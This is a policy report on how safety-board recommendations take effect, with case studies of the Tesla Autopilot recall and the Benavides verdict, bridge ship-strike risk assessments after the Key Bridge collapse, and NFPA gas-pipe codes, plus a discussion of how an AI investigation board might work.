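NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot on August 13, 2021. The recall came 28 months later, on December 12, 2023, when Tesla filed a defect report covering every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. In the report, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

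Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update added controls on using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways and near traffic controls such as stoplights. It also suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*. The update partly provided the monitoring that the NTSB had requested in H-17-42, but it fell short of H-17-41 because drivers could still use Autosteer on other roads.

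Nearly 90% of the cars had the remedy, a software update, by the end of March 2024. By the end of 2025, 98.8% had it, or 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But NHTSA doubted whether the update was good enough. In April 2024 it closed the original investigation and opened an inquiry into the remedy, because cars had crashed after the recall and some of the agency's own tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also worked only if the driver opted in, and the driver could later reverse it (F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024)).

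NHTSA appears not to have announced a result of that inquiry. In March 2026 it moved a separate investigation, into Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, to engineering analysis. That stage typically precedes a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Cause or coincidence?

From the dates alone, the recall looks like a delayed success for the NTSB. The board described the problem in 2017, and six years later Tesla recalled two million cars over much the same problem. The board also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects, which it began doing the next year.

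But NHTSA had the NTSB's analysis in 2018 and declined to act on it. NHTSA (2020) responded in June to the request to evaluate Autopilot, and the agency opened its investigation 14 months later. It also had evidence of its own, from at least 13 crashes it identified during the investigation. Looking for defects in cars is part of its job whether or not the NTSB asks.

The recall's scope is another reason to doubt that NHTSA was carrying out the board's recommendations. The recall dealt with only one company's defect. If NHTSA had been following the recommendations, it would probably have checked every carmaker's safeguards or started on a standard for driver monitoring. According to the NTSB's list, there is still no performance standard for driver monitoring or for partial automation in general.

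The recommendations may well have influenced NHTSA, because the board had explained the weakness in detail and kept raising it in public. But Tesla agreed to a recall only after an investigation by NHTSA, which has power over its cars. The recommendations were used more directly in a lawsuit that ended with a jury verdict against the company.

### A calculation that nobody had to make

On March 26, 2024, the containership *Dali* lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew.

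The NTSB had been concerned about ships hitting bridges for more than 40 years. After a ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, the board asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) to develop standards for protecting bridge piers. It also asked for a study of which existing bridges lacked adequate protection. The board closed the request for standards as acceptable in December 1984, although the FHWA could cite only research and did not yet have a standard.

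In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents state highway departments, published the standard, a method for calculating how likely a ship is to bring down a bridge. Since 1994 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has required designers of new bridges on the National Highway System to use a version of it. For older bridges, AASHTO only recommended the calculation, in 1991 and again in 2009.

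No federal rule required bridge owners to do the calculation. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) explains that FHWA can make owners assess how much traffic weight an existing bridge can carry, but its legal authority goes no further. AASHTO cannot compel anyone. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, therefore broke no rule by not doing the calculation.

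Maryland officials knew about the gap by March 2006, when a state transportation official said at a harbor safety committee meeting that AASHTO's guide did not apply to the area's bridges because they all dated from before 1991. The authority's representative also said there that the Key Bridge's designers had not meant it to withstand being hit by a large ship. The committee kept discussing pier protection for years afterward, according to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

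The calculation multiplies five quantities:

> annual frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships of a given type and size that pass in a year. PA is the probability that one of them goes off course, PG the probability that it then hits a particular pier, and PC the probability that the impact brings the bridge down. PF runs from 1, if nothing protects the pier, to 0, if barriers or land protect it completely. Engineers repeat the calculation for every kind of ship and every exposed pier, then add up the results. AASHTO's threshold for a critical or essential bridge is 0.0001 a year, or one collapse in 10,000 years. For other bridges it is one in 1,000 years.

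NTSB investigators calculated the Key Bridge's risk of collapse themselves. They found an annual frequency of 0.0029, or about one collapse in 340 years, which is 29 times the threshold. Almost all of the risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel.

The investigators then looked for other bridges in the same position. FHWA and the states had identified 176 bridges over waterways that ocean-going ships use, and the investigators also checked 224 belonging to the Army Corps of Engineers. They kept the 101 that had opened before 1996, had at least 80 feet of clearance and had piers in the water. Of these, 72 had enough large ships passing underneath to create a measurable risk. The owners of only four had recently done the calculation and were acting on it or about to. The other 68 bridges were in 19 states and had 30 owners.

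On March 20, 2025, the NTSB wrote to every owner, naming the bridges concerned. In H-25-3, it asked the owner to do AASHTO's calculation and report whether each bridge was over the threshold. In H-25-4, it asked the owner of any bridge over the threshold to develop and carry out a plan to reduce the risk. It marked both recommendations as urgent and requested an answer within 30 days. It also asked FHWA, the Coast Guard and the Corps of Engineers to form a team to help the owners, which they did. FHWA's *NTSB Francis Scott Key Bridge Investigation Urgent Recommendations*, a briefing for owners, explains the calculation step by step and lists whom to contact.

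Maryland had still not assessed its Chesapeake Bay Bridge in October 2024, half a year after the collapse in Baltimore. "There's no excuse," Homendy said, The Daily Record (2025) reported.

### What the owners found

The owners responded quickly by the NTSB's usual standards. By November 18, 2025, eight months after the recommendation, the board had 27 replies, which covered all 30 owners because three state transportation departments had each answered for another owner in their state. Thirteen of the 27 respondents had finished the calculation, and the NTSB closed H-25-3 for them as "Acceptable Action". The other 14 had begun the work or were hiring consultants to do it.

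The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* lists the result for each bridge a week later:

| Owner's report, November 25, 2025 | Bridges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold | 14 | Both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, Benjamin Franklin Bridge, Coronado Bridge |
| Under the threshold | 22 | Brooklyn Bridge, George Washington Bridge, the rebuilt Sunshine Skyway |
| Calculation in progress | 32 | Golden Gate Bridge, Mackinac Bridge, all six Corps of Engineers bridges |

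So the owners had results for 36 of the 68 bridges, and 14 of those 36 were over the threshold. The NTSB did not check the owners' figures. Its investigation report counts five owners with a bridge over the threshold, but its later list adds the Newark Bay Bridge in New Jersey and the Coronado Bridge in California, which brings the number of owners to seven.

In July 2026, 16 months after the NTSB's letter, the Mackinac Bridge Authority in Michigan reviewed a consultant's report that put its bridge under the threshold, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). A collapse is very unlikely for a bridge under the threshold, but still possible.

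Not every calculation was a response to the letters. Maryland hired a consultant to assess the two Chesapeake Bay spans in spring 2024, soon after the Key Bridge fell and about a year before the NTSB wrote. Some other owners may also have been preparing to act. Even so, a year after the collapse the NTSB could find only four of the 72 bridges with a recent assessment and a plan. Eight months after its letters, the owners of all the others had at least started the work or were arranging for it.

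### Who pays for protection

The November 2025 list describes risk-reduction planning as "in progress" for all 14 bridges over the threshold. The Delaware River Port Authority, which owns two of them, told the NTSB about a rehabilitation project already under way, and the NTSB graded this "Open—Acceptable Alternate Response".

The Delaware Memorial Bridge is not one of the 68, but its owner's experience suggests what the next steps could involve. In 2015 the owner set aside $2.5 million just to design new dolphins, free-standing structures in the water that stop or deflect a ship before it reaches a pier. It then obtained a Corps of Engineers permit, persuaded two governors to approve the cost, raised tolls to cover at least part of it, and issued bonds. According to The Maritime Executive (2025), construction of the eight dolphins began in 2024 and the owner expected to finish by the end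 of 2025, about ten years after it funded the design.

In November 2025 the NTSB recommended a step that owners could take sooner. It asked 20 of them, each with a bridge over the threshold or a calculation still to finish, to consider systems that stop traffic from driving onto a bridge when a ship is about to hit it (H-25-30). In September 2026 a Coast Guard report found that ports across the country remained vulnerable to a similar collapse, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* (2026).

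### Why the bridge owners answered

The NTSB first asked the bridge owners to calculate a number. AASHTO had published the formula and the threshold decades earlier, so there was little to argue about, and anyone could see whether an owner had answered. The calculation took some effort because engineers need data on ships, currents and the strength of each pier, and ten of the owners used consultants. But an owner could satisfy the recommendation, H-25-3, without closing a lane or building anything.

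The board asked the carmakers for something vaguer and more expensive than what it asked of the bridge owners. There was no standard for "effective" driver monitoring, so the board had to judge each company's description of its own system. To comply with H-17-41, Tesla would have had to stop customers from using a feature on roads where they were used to having it.

Cost and clarity do not fully explain the different responses. Five other carmakers received the same request as Tesla and replied. They may have had less to change, but a reply required only a letter. The private company that runs the Chicago Skyway also replied and began the calculation, so public ownership was not essential either.

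The bridge owners' history is the best evidence that an easy request is not enough. AASHTO had recommended the same calculation in 1991 and 2009, when it was just as specific and as easy to check, and most owners had not acted on it. AASHTO had addressed owners in general, whereas the NTSB wrote to each one about particular bridges, a year after a collapse that had killed six people. The NTSB also asked for an answer within a month, offered federal help, and published the replies side by side, so an owner that ignored the letter would have stood out. It is not possible to say how much each of these differences contributed, because they all came together.

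H-25-4 is the closer parallel to the Tesla recommendations because it is the one that costs the owners money to carry out. Their good grades on it so far are for plans, and the board could still downgrade them if they don't act on those plans. The board would then be in a weaker position than it was with Tesla, because NHTSA eventually used its own powers there, while FHWA has no authority to order a bridge owner even to do the calculation.

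## Recommendations as evidence in court: Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla faced no penalty for leaving the NTSB's 2017 letter unanswered. But if a company ignores a recommendation and someone is later hurt in the way the investigators described, the victim can sue and may be able to use the letter to help prove that the company knew of the danger. A recommendation can create a legal risk even where no regulator will act on it. The size of that risk depends partly on whether the court lets the jury see the letter.

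In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami, Judge Beth Bloom relied on one of the 2017 recommendations in deciding that a jury could consider punitive damages against Tesla. She then ruled that the jury could not hear about the recommendation.

### From warning to liability

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant knew or should have known of a danger, that a feasible remedy existed, and that the defendant did not adopt it. A dated recommendation can help prove all three, because it describes the danger and the remedy, and the board's public file shows what the recipient did next. The plaintiff must also prove that the missing remedy caused the injury. A recommendation helps less with that, because the investigators wrote it about a different accident.

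Under strict liability, a product claim can succeed without proof of carelessness if the product was defective when the manufacturer sold it. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A recommendation may describe such a design.

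A plaintiff who wins either kind of claim receives compensatory damages, which pay for the harm. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. In Florida, they require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The standard against a carmaker is "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Meeting it depends heavily on what the company knew. A company that misjudged a risk may only have been careless, but one that had a written description of the risk and kept selling the product unchanged is easier to call reckless.

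### The bar on the board's reports

Congress has made NTSB findings hard to use in this way. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, "no part of a report of the Board" may be admitted or used in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report".

The NTSB's regulations (49 CFR Part 835) distinguish the board's accident report, which contains its conclusions, including the probable cause, from the factual accident report, which contains an individual investigator's findings. Courts admit the factual report because, as a federal appeals court held in 1999, it is not a report "of the Board". But a litigant cannot get around the bar on board reports by quoting only the facts from one. In a case over a helicopter part, a federal court in Washington State struck out a board report, and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that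 factual information was admissible (Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*).

Section 1154(b) does not mention recommendation letters, so a plaintiff can argue that a letter is not a report, or that it is offered only to show what the defendant knew. Courts have not been receptive to such arguments. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB's report to support several claims, including one for punitive damages. United and General Electric, which had made the engines, objected, and the court treated the board's reports as barred (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991). In 2007 a federal judge in New Jersey applied the same reasoning to recommendations. The judge wrote that if litigants could use recommendations to prove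 or disprove liability, the litigants would have too strong a motive to influence what the board said.

Bloom went further in *Benavides* and excluded recommendations offered as evidence of notice, meaning that the defendant knew of the danger. Her decision does not bind other courts, and most of the rulings she cited concern accident reports, not letters, so another judge could decide differently.

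The Chemical Safety Board's statute is clearer. It bars the board's "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" from suits for damages over the matters it has investigated (42 U.S.C. § 7412).

### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

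The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. According to its manual, drivers should use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. The software did not stop McGee from using it on Card Sound Road, though the NTSB had recommended exactly that kind of safeguard in H-17-41. The NTSB's other recommendation, H-17-42, was for better monitoring of drivers. In three months of owning the car, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver has ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again.

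The link between the missing safeguards and the crash was still open to dispute. McGee admitted he was responsible for watching the road. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the controls Tesla added in its 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented it, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot by the day of the crash.

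### A recommendation the judge could use and the jury could not

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom to rule out punitive damages, arguing that the only evidence for them was the 2023 recall, which it said was inadmissible. Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 26, 2025). She found enough evidence without the recall to send the question to a jury. The first item she cited was H-17-41, as quoted in Cummings's report. (The order dates the recommendation to 2016, the year of the crash that prompted it.) She also cited Tesla's public statements about Autopilot and evidence that the company could have restricted the system to suitable roads. She concluded that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life to develop its product and maximize profit.

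The recommendation also helped Bloom distinguish a recent decision in Tesla's favor. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to let the family of Jeremy Banner, who died in another Autopilot crash in 2019, seek punitive damages. The court called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and found that it met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom said that the Banner case was at an earlier stage and that its record apparently contained no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it.

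Seventeen days later, just before the trial, Bloom excluded the board's reports and recommendations (the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025)). Section 1154(b) forbids a report to be "used" as well as admitted, so on this reading the June decision may have been wrong to rely on H-17-41.

The plaintiffs asked Bloom to reconsider. They argued that the statute covers only suits over the accident in the report, and the NTSB had written H-17-41 after a different one, the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown. A broader reading, they said, would leave the words "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report" with no purpose. Bloom answered that a "matter" could also be the alleged design defect, which both crashes had in common. Her reading is awkward for anyone hoping to use a recommendation as a warning, because the bar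 applies more clearly the more a later accident resembles the one the board investigated.

The jury could still hear about the danger from other sources. Bloom admitted evidence of three earlier crashes, including Brown's and Banner's, and allowed the plaintiffs to use NTSB investigators' factual reports on them. One of the three drivers had been watching a movie and another had been asleep. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), issued during the trial, also admitted part of a report from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. The report covered 211 front-end collisions, but the plaintiffs could use only those before the Key Largo crash, and only to show notice. No statute bars NHTSA's reports in the way that section 1154(b) bars the NTSB's, which kept the jury from learning that the NTSB had told Tesla in 2017 what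 to change.

In a footnote, Bloom added that a warning could count as notice even if it reached Tesla after McGee bought his car, because Tesla could have updated the software at any time before the crash. A manufacturer of ordinary hardware can do much less about products it has already sold. If other courts follow this reasoning, every warning that a company receives while its products are in use could count as notice if it updates those products remotely.

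### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it awarded Benavides Leon's parents a combined $59 million for their pain and suffering, and further compensation to them and to Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Many similar cases had ended before trial because courts dismissed them or Tesla settled.

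The jury seems to have agreed with the NTSB without hearing from it. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla had not confined it to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive (Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). NTSB recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42 addressed the same two problems.

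The jury's reasons for punishing Tesla are less clear, because it made no specific findings on the company's culpability. The plaintiffs had also suggested at trial that Tesla deleted data from the crash. Electrek reported that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Jurors may have cared more about the missing data than about any earlier warning. The recommendation helped the plaintiffs get the punitive claim to a jury, but there is no good reason to conclude that it led the jury to award the $200 million.

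Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. In its motion, Tesla (2025) objected to the evidence about data, to Elon Musk's statements and to the other crashes, which had been the jury's main evidence of notice. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, whose attorneys general have filed a brief on punitive damages. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

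Much of the dispute is about arithmetic. Tesla says Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant itself has to pay, and that the Constitution allows no more than an equal amount here. The possible outcomes differ widely:

| If the appeals court | Tesla pays about |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole award | $243 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170 million |
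| Limits them to an amount equal to that share | $85 million |
| Removes them entirely | $43 million |
| Rejects Tesla's liability altogether | Nothing |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, makes the argument with the most consequences for future recommendations, that courts should not punish a manufacturer that met its industry's standards and took steps to reduce the risk. The Chamber of Commerce adds that in 2019 it was not industry custom to restrict driver-assistance systems by location, watch drivers with cameras or brake for hazards outside the lane. It warns that large verdicts over missing features will discourage companies from offering new safety technology, and that some of the features cause problems of their own, such as cars braking for obstacles that aren't there.

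Investigators often recommend a change because the industry has not yet made it. If following existing industry practice were a complete defense to punitive damages, a company could ignore a recommendation with little extra risk until its competitors adopted it. But a recommendation is one body's opinion and can be mistaken or too costly. Tesla pointed out in the case that NHTSA had declined to follow the NTSB on Autopilot.

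Even a verdict that survives appeal does not mean that Tesla has adopted the recommendations, because the court ordered it to pay money but did not require it to change its cars. Some cases also end without a public decision, as when Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026 (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

### Should an AI board's findings be admissible?

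Anyone drafting a law for an AI investigation board would have to decide whether to copy section 1154(b). Without a regulator to enforce recommendations, fear of a lawsuit might be one of the few reasons for a developer to follow them. If a jury could see the recommendation letter, a company that declined to follow it would want a good reason on file. Victims would also benefit, since few can afford to investigate a complex system themselves.

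The main objection is that companies would tell investigators less. An engineer who explains a design flaw to the board would be helping to write a document that the company's opponents could use in court. Companies would also have more reason to fight over the wording. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the NTSB already gives aircraft manufacturers access to its investigations and routinely asks for their input on its final report, but rarely gives pilots and their families the same opportunity. If reports were admissible, that imbalance would affect trials as well. A cautious board might then write vaguer recommendations, which would be less useful for safety.

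The amount of candor that would be lost is as uncertain here as it is with the protection of witnesses. The law could also protect what people say in interviews and still let courts admit the board's conclusions as evidence, although a company's lawyers would know that the interviews lead to those conclusions.

As a compromise, a judge could admit a recommendation only to prove that the company had been warned by a certain date, as Bloom did with NHTSA's crash records, and tell jurors not to treat it as proof of a defect. Some jurors would probably do so anyway, and defendants would want to challenge the board's reasoning, which could draw investigators into the trial. Safe-harbor proposals, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting AI incidents, are another attempt to manage the same conflict.

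Whether or not its conclusions can be used in court, an AI board could publish its investigators' factual findings as a separate document, as the NTSB does. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could use the NTSB's evidence about earlier crashes only because it existed outside the NTSB board's reports.

### Chatbots as products

Families are already suing AI companies under product-liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the company's chatbot app. The company argued in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January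 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

Under Conway's approach, recommendations to check users' ages or end a conversation when a user seems to be in danger would fit a product claim fairly well, but recommendations about which opinions a model should express would not.

No investigation board warns AI companies, so plaintiffs look in the companies' own records for evidence that they had notice of a danger. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If the allegation is correct, the company had much more specific notice than a general recommendation could give, because the flags concerned the person who died. A board's letter would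 add an independent statement of what the company should change for all users.

Bloom's point about software updates could also apply to chatbots. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't change those copies, so a later warning would be weaker evidence against the developer.

### What insurers can require

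Insurers have an interest in cases like *Benavides*. Their main American trade association, whose members write nearly 63% of the country's property and casualty insurance, joined the Chamber's brief asking the appeals court to reverse the verdict.

Some insurers have been preparing to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley had earlier drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurers can choose whether to use such clauses, so the clauses don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

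Others sell insurance for AI specifically. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back the policies, and Armilla assesses each system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has written a safety standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard.

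An insurer of this kind could require a customer to carry out a board's recommendation before renewing its policy, or charge the customer more for refusing. The obligation would come from the insurance contract, so no court would have to admit the recommendation as evidence. This would work best with smaller companies that build products on other firms' models and need insurance to win customers. The largest frontier developers may be able to bear the risk without insurance.

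## The Chemical Safety Board and the writers of industry codes

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) often asks for changes to industry codes, which can reach every company that does a particular kind of work, whereas an insurer can impose a recommendation only on its own customers. The CSB has operated since 1998 and has about $14 million a year to investigate explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial sites. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, can fine employers and write regulations.

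After two gas explosions in 2009 and 2010, the CSB asked OSHA to write a regulation and asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organization, to write a code. The NFPA published its code in 2011. Ten years later, OSHA told the CSB that it still did not intend to write the regulation.

### Two gas explosions

Before a new gas pipe can feed an appliance, workers have to purge it by pushing the air out with gas. On June 9, 2009, a technician was purging a pipe for a new water heater at ConAgra's Slim Jim factory in Garner, North Carolina. The heater was hard to light, so the purging went on unusually long, and gas collected inside the building until it exploded. Four people died and 67 were injured. The gas codes of the time did not require workers to vent the gas outdoors, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board urges new codes for gas purging following fatal explosion*.

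On February 4, 2010, the CSB asked the NFPA and the International Code Council (ICC), which writes model building and fire codes, to ban indoor purging. Both had amended their codes for industrial and other large buildings by October (Moure-Eraso, 2011, *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso on Adoption of Updated Purging Requirements*).

Three days after the CSB made that request, workers at Kleen Energy, a power plant under construction in Middletown, Connecticut, were clearing debris from new fuel pipes with a "gas blow". They forced natural gas through the pipes at about 650 pounds per square inch and released it outdoors. The gas gathered in a congested area near the power building and ignited, killing six workers and injuring at least 50. A ban on indoor purging would not have helped, because the workers were already venting the gas outdoors. The NFPA's fuel gas code also exempted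 power plants.

The CSB concluded that gas blows were inherently unsafe and that crews could clean the pipes with compressed air or nitrogen instead. Many companies already used safer methods, according to its *Urgent Recommendation* of June 2010. The board issued 18 urgent recommendations after the accident. It asked the NFPA to remove the exemption for power plants and require a cleaning method that did not use flammable gas.

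The NFPA offered instead to write a new standard, under an expedited procedure it had never used before. It argued that changing the scope of an existing code would be slow and would leave out other industries that handle gas. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* reports that the NFPA developed and approved the standard, NFPA 56, in less than 24 weeks, compared with the usual 104. The full wait was longer, about a year from the request to the provisional version in the summer of 2011. The first regular edition followed in 2013.

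NFPA 56 prohibits using flammable gas to clean pipes. It also requires written procedures and training, and covers purging, the operation that went wrong at ConAgra. The board closed the recommendation in September 2013 as "Exceeds Recommended Action", its highest grade.

### How NFPA 56 became binding

Insurance Journal reported that NFPA 56 was not binding when the NFPA introduced it, but that state legislatures and OSHA could use it to write binding rules.

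Connecticut had already banned the use of flammable gas to clean power plant pipes. The state approved the ban on July 8, 2011, after the CSB asked its governor and legislature for one, according to Safety+Health's *CSB praises Connecticut for banning flammable gas blows*. Violators risk a fine of up to $100,000, two years in prison, or both. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, also bars certain developers from building until they hire an independent inspector to watch the cleaning. But it applies only to power plants, and in September 2011 no other state had a similar law.

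The ICC's International Fire Code offered a way to apply NFPA 56 in many more places. The ICC writes the code as a model, and states and cities adopt it into law, usually with some changes. The 2015 edition prohibits gas blows and requires cleaning and purging to comply with NFPA 56. A legislature that adopts that edition therefore makes NFPA 56 binding too, perhaps without discussing gas pipes. Lawyers call this adoption by reference. More than 40 states already used the ICC's fire or fuel gas codes, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Chair Applauds Changes to ICC Codes Addressing Gas Blow Pipe Cleaning* (2014).

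That figure overstates how quickly the ban spread, because a government adopts a particular edition and may keep it for years. In 2011, for example, Tennessee was still using the fire code's 2006 edition. A state or city that had not passed its own ban on gas blows was covered only once it adopted the 2015 edition or a later one.

Contracts can make a code binding without legislation. Rolls-Royce, which makes turbines for power plants, now forbids cleaning pipes with flammable gas wherever its contract makes it responsible for their cleanliness, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2015). Insurers also write standards. The Board's *Status Change Summary* (2026) records that Didion Milling, a Wisconsin corn miller that had a fatal dust explosion in 2017, now maintains its dust-collection equipment to requirements from OSHA, the NFPA and the insurer FM Global. A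 code from an AI standards body would need similar backing from contracts or insurers.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose piping code covers power plants, took much longer to act than the NFPA. The CSB asked it in June 2010 to require safer cleaning methods and in March 2015 graded its response unacceptable, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015). In the 2018 edition of its code, ASME advised readers that cleaning and purging "may be subject to the requirements of NFPA Standard 56". This only tentatively refers readers to the NFPA's ban, but the CSB had told ASME that a reference to NFPA 56 would be enough. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2020) grades ASME's response acceptable.

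### What OSHA did instead

OSHA has standards for propane, hydrogen and acetylene but none for natural gas, although the sectors it covers use 80% of the natural gas consumed in the United States. The CSB asked OSHA to prohibit gas blows, restrict purging and stop work wherever gas in the air rises above a set level.

Federal law gives the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, 180 days to answer a CSB recommendation. OSHA answered several times. Its last reply, in April 2021, repeated that it did not intend to write a rule and would rely on the "general duty clause", according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). This clause of the federal workplace safety law requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously hurt them. To cite an employer under it, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognized and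 that the employer had a feasible way to deal with it. OSHA planned to use NFPA 56 and its own warning letter as evidence of both.

So the private code gave OSHA a reason not to write a regulation. OSHA's position has some basis, because NFPA 56 can now count against an employer even in a state that has never adopted it. But the agency has to make the case afresh each time, whereas with a regulation it would only have to show that the employer had broken it.

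The CSB closed the recommendation in July 2021. The four addressees whose replies are described above ended up as follows:

| Addressee | What it did | Final grade | Time from request to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFPA | Wrote NFPA 56 | Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | 3 years |
| Rolls-Royce | Warned customers and barred gas blows under some contracts | Closed—Acceptable Action | 5 years |
| ASME | Told readers that NFPA 56 may apply | Closed—Acceptable Action | 10 years |
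| OSHA | Declined to write a regulation | Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | 11 years |

None of these grades measures how many construction crews stopped using gas, and companies may lack proper procedures even when a code has been published. In August 2025 an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people. The CSB's chairperson, Steve Owens, blamed "an ad hoc informal procedure" among other causes (Chemical Safety Board (2026)). The workers were not doing a gas blow, but NFPA 56 also covers other work. A year after the explosion the board asked U.S. Steel to write a procedure, in line with guidance such as NFPA 56, for washing valves with pressurized water. It also asked a contractor, MPW Industrial Services, to write procedures for cleaning gas pipes. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists both recommendations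 as still awaiting a response or an evaluation.

### The dust standard

Combustible dust is a harder problem than gas blows, where the ban covered a single practice that had a cheap substitute. Sugar, plastic, wood and many metals can explode when fine particles hang in the air. A small explosion can throw settled dust into the air, where it fuels larger ones. The hazard exists in thousands of very different workplaces, and preventing explosions takes some combination of cleaning, ventilation, equipment design and training.

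Three dust explosions killed 14 workers in 2003 at factories making rubber medical parts, fiberglass products and aluminum wheels. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) then looked for similar incidents and found 281 between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718 in 44 states, according to its *Status Change Summary*. In November 2006 the board recommended that OSHA write a dust standard for general industry.

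OSHA began a program of targeted inspections in October 2007. Four months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt beneath its silos, and dust had built up inside the enclosure. The first explosion happened there and set off others throughout the plant, and fourteen workers died.

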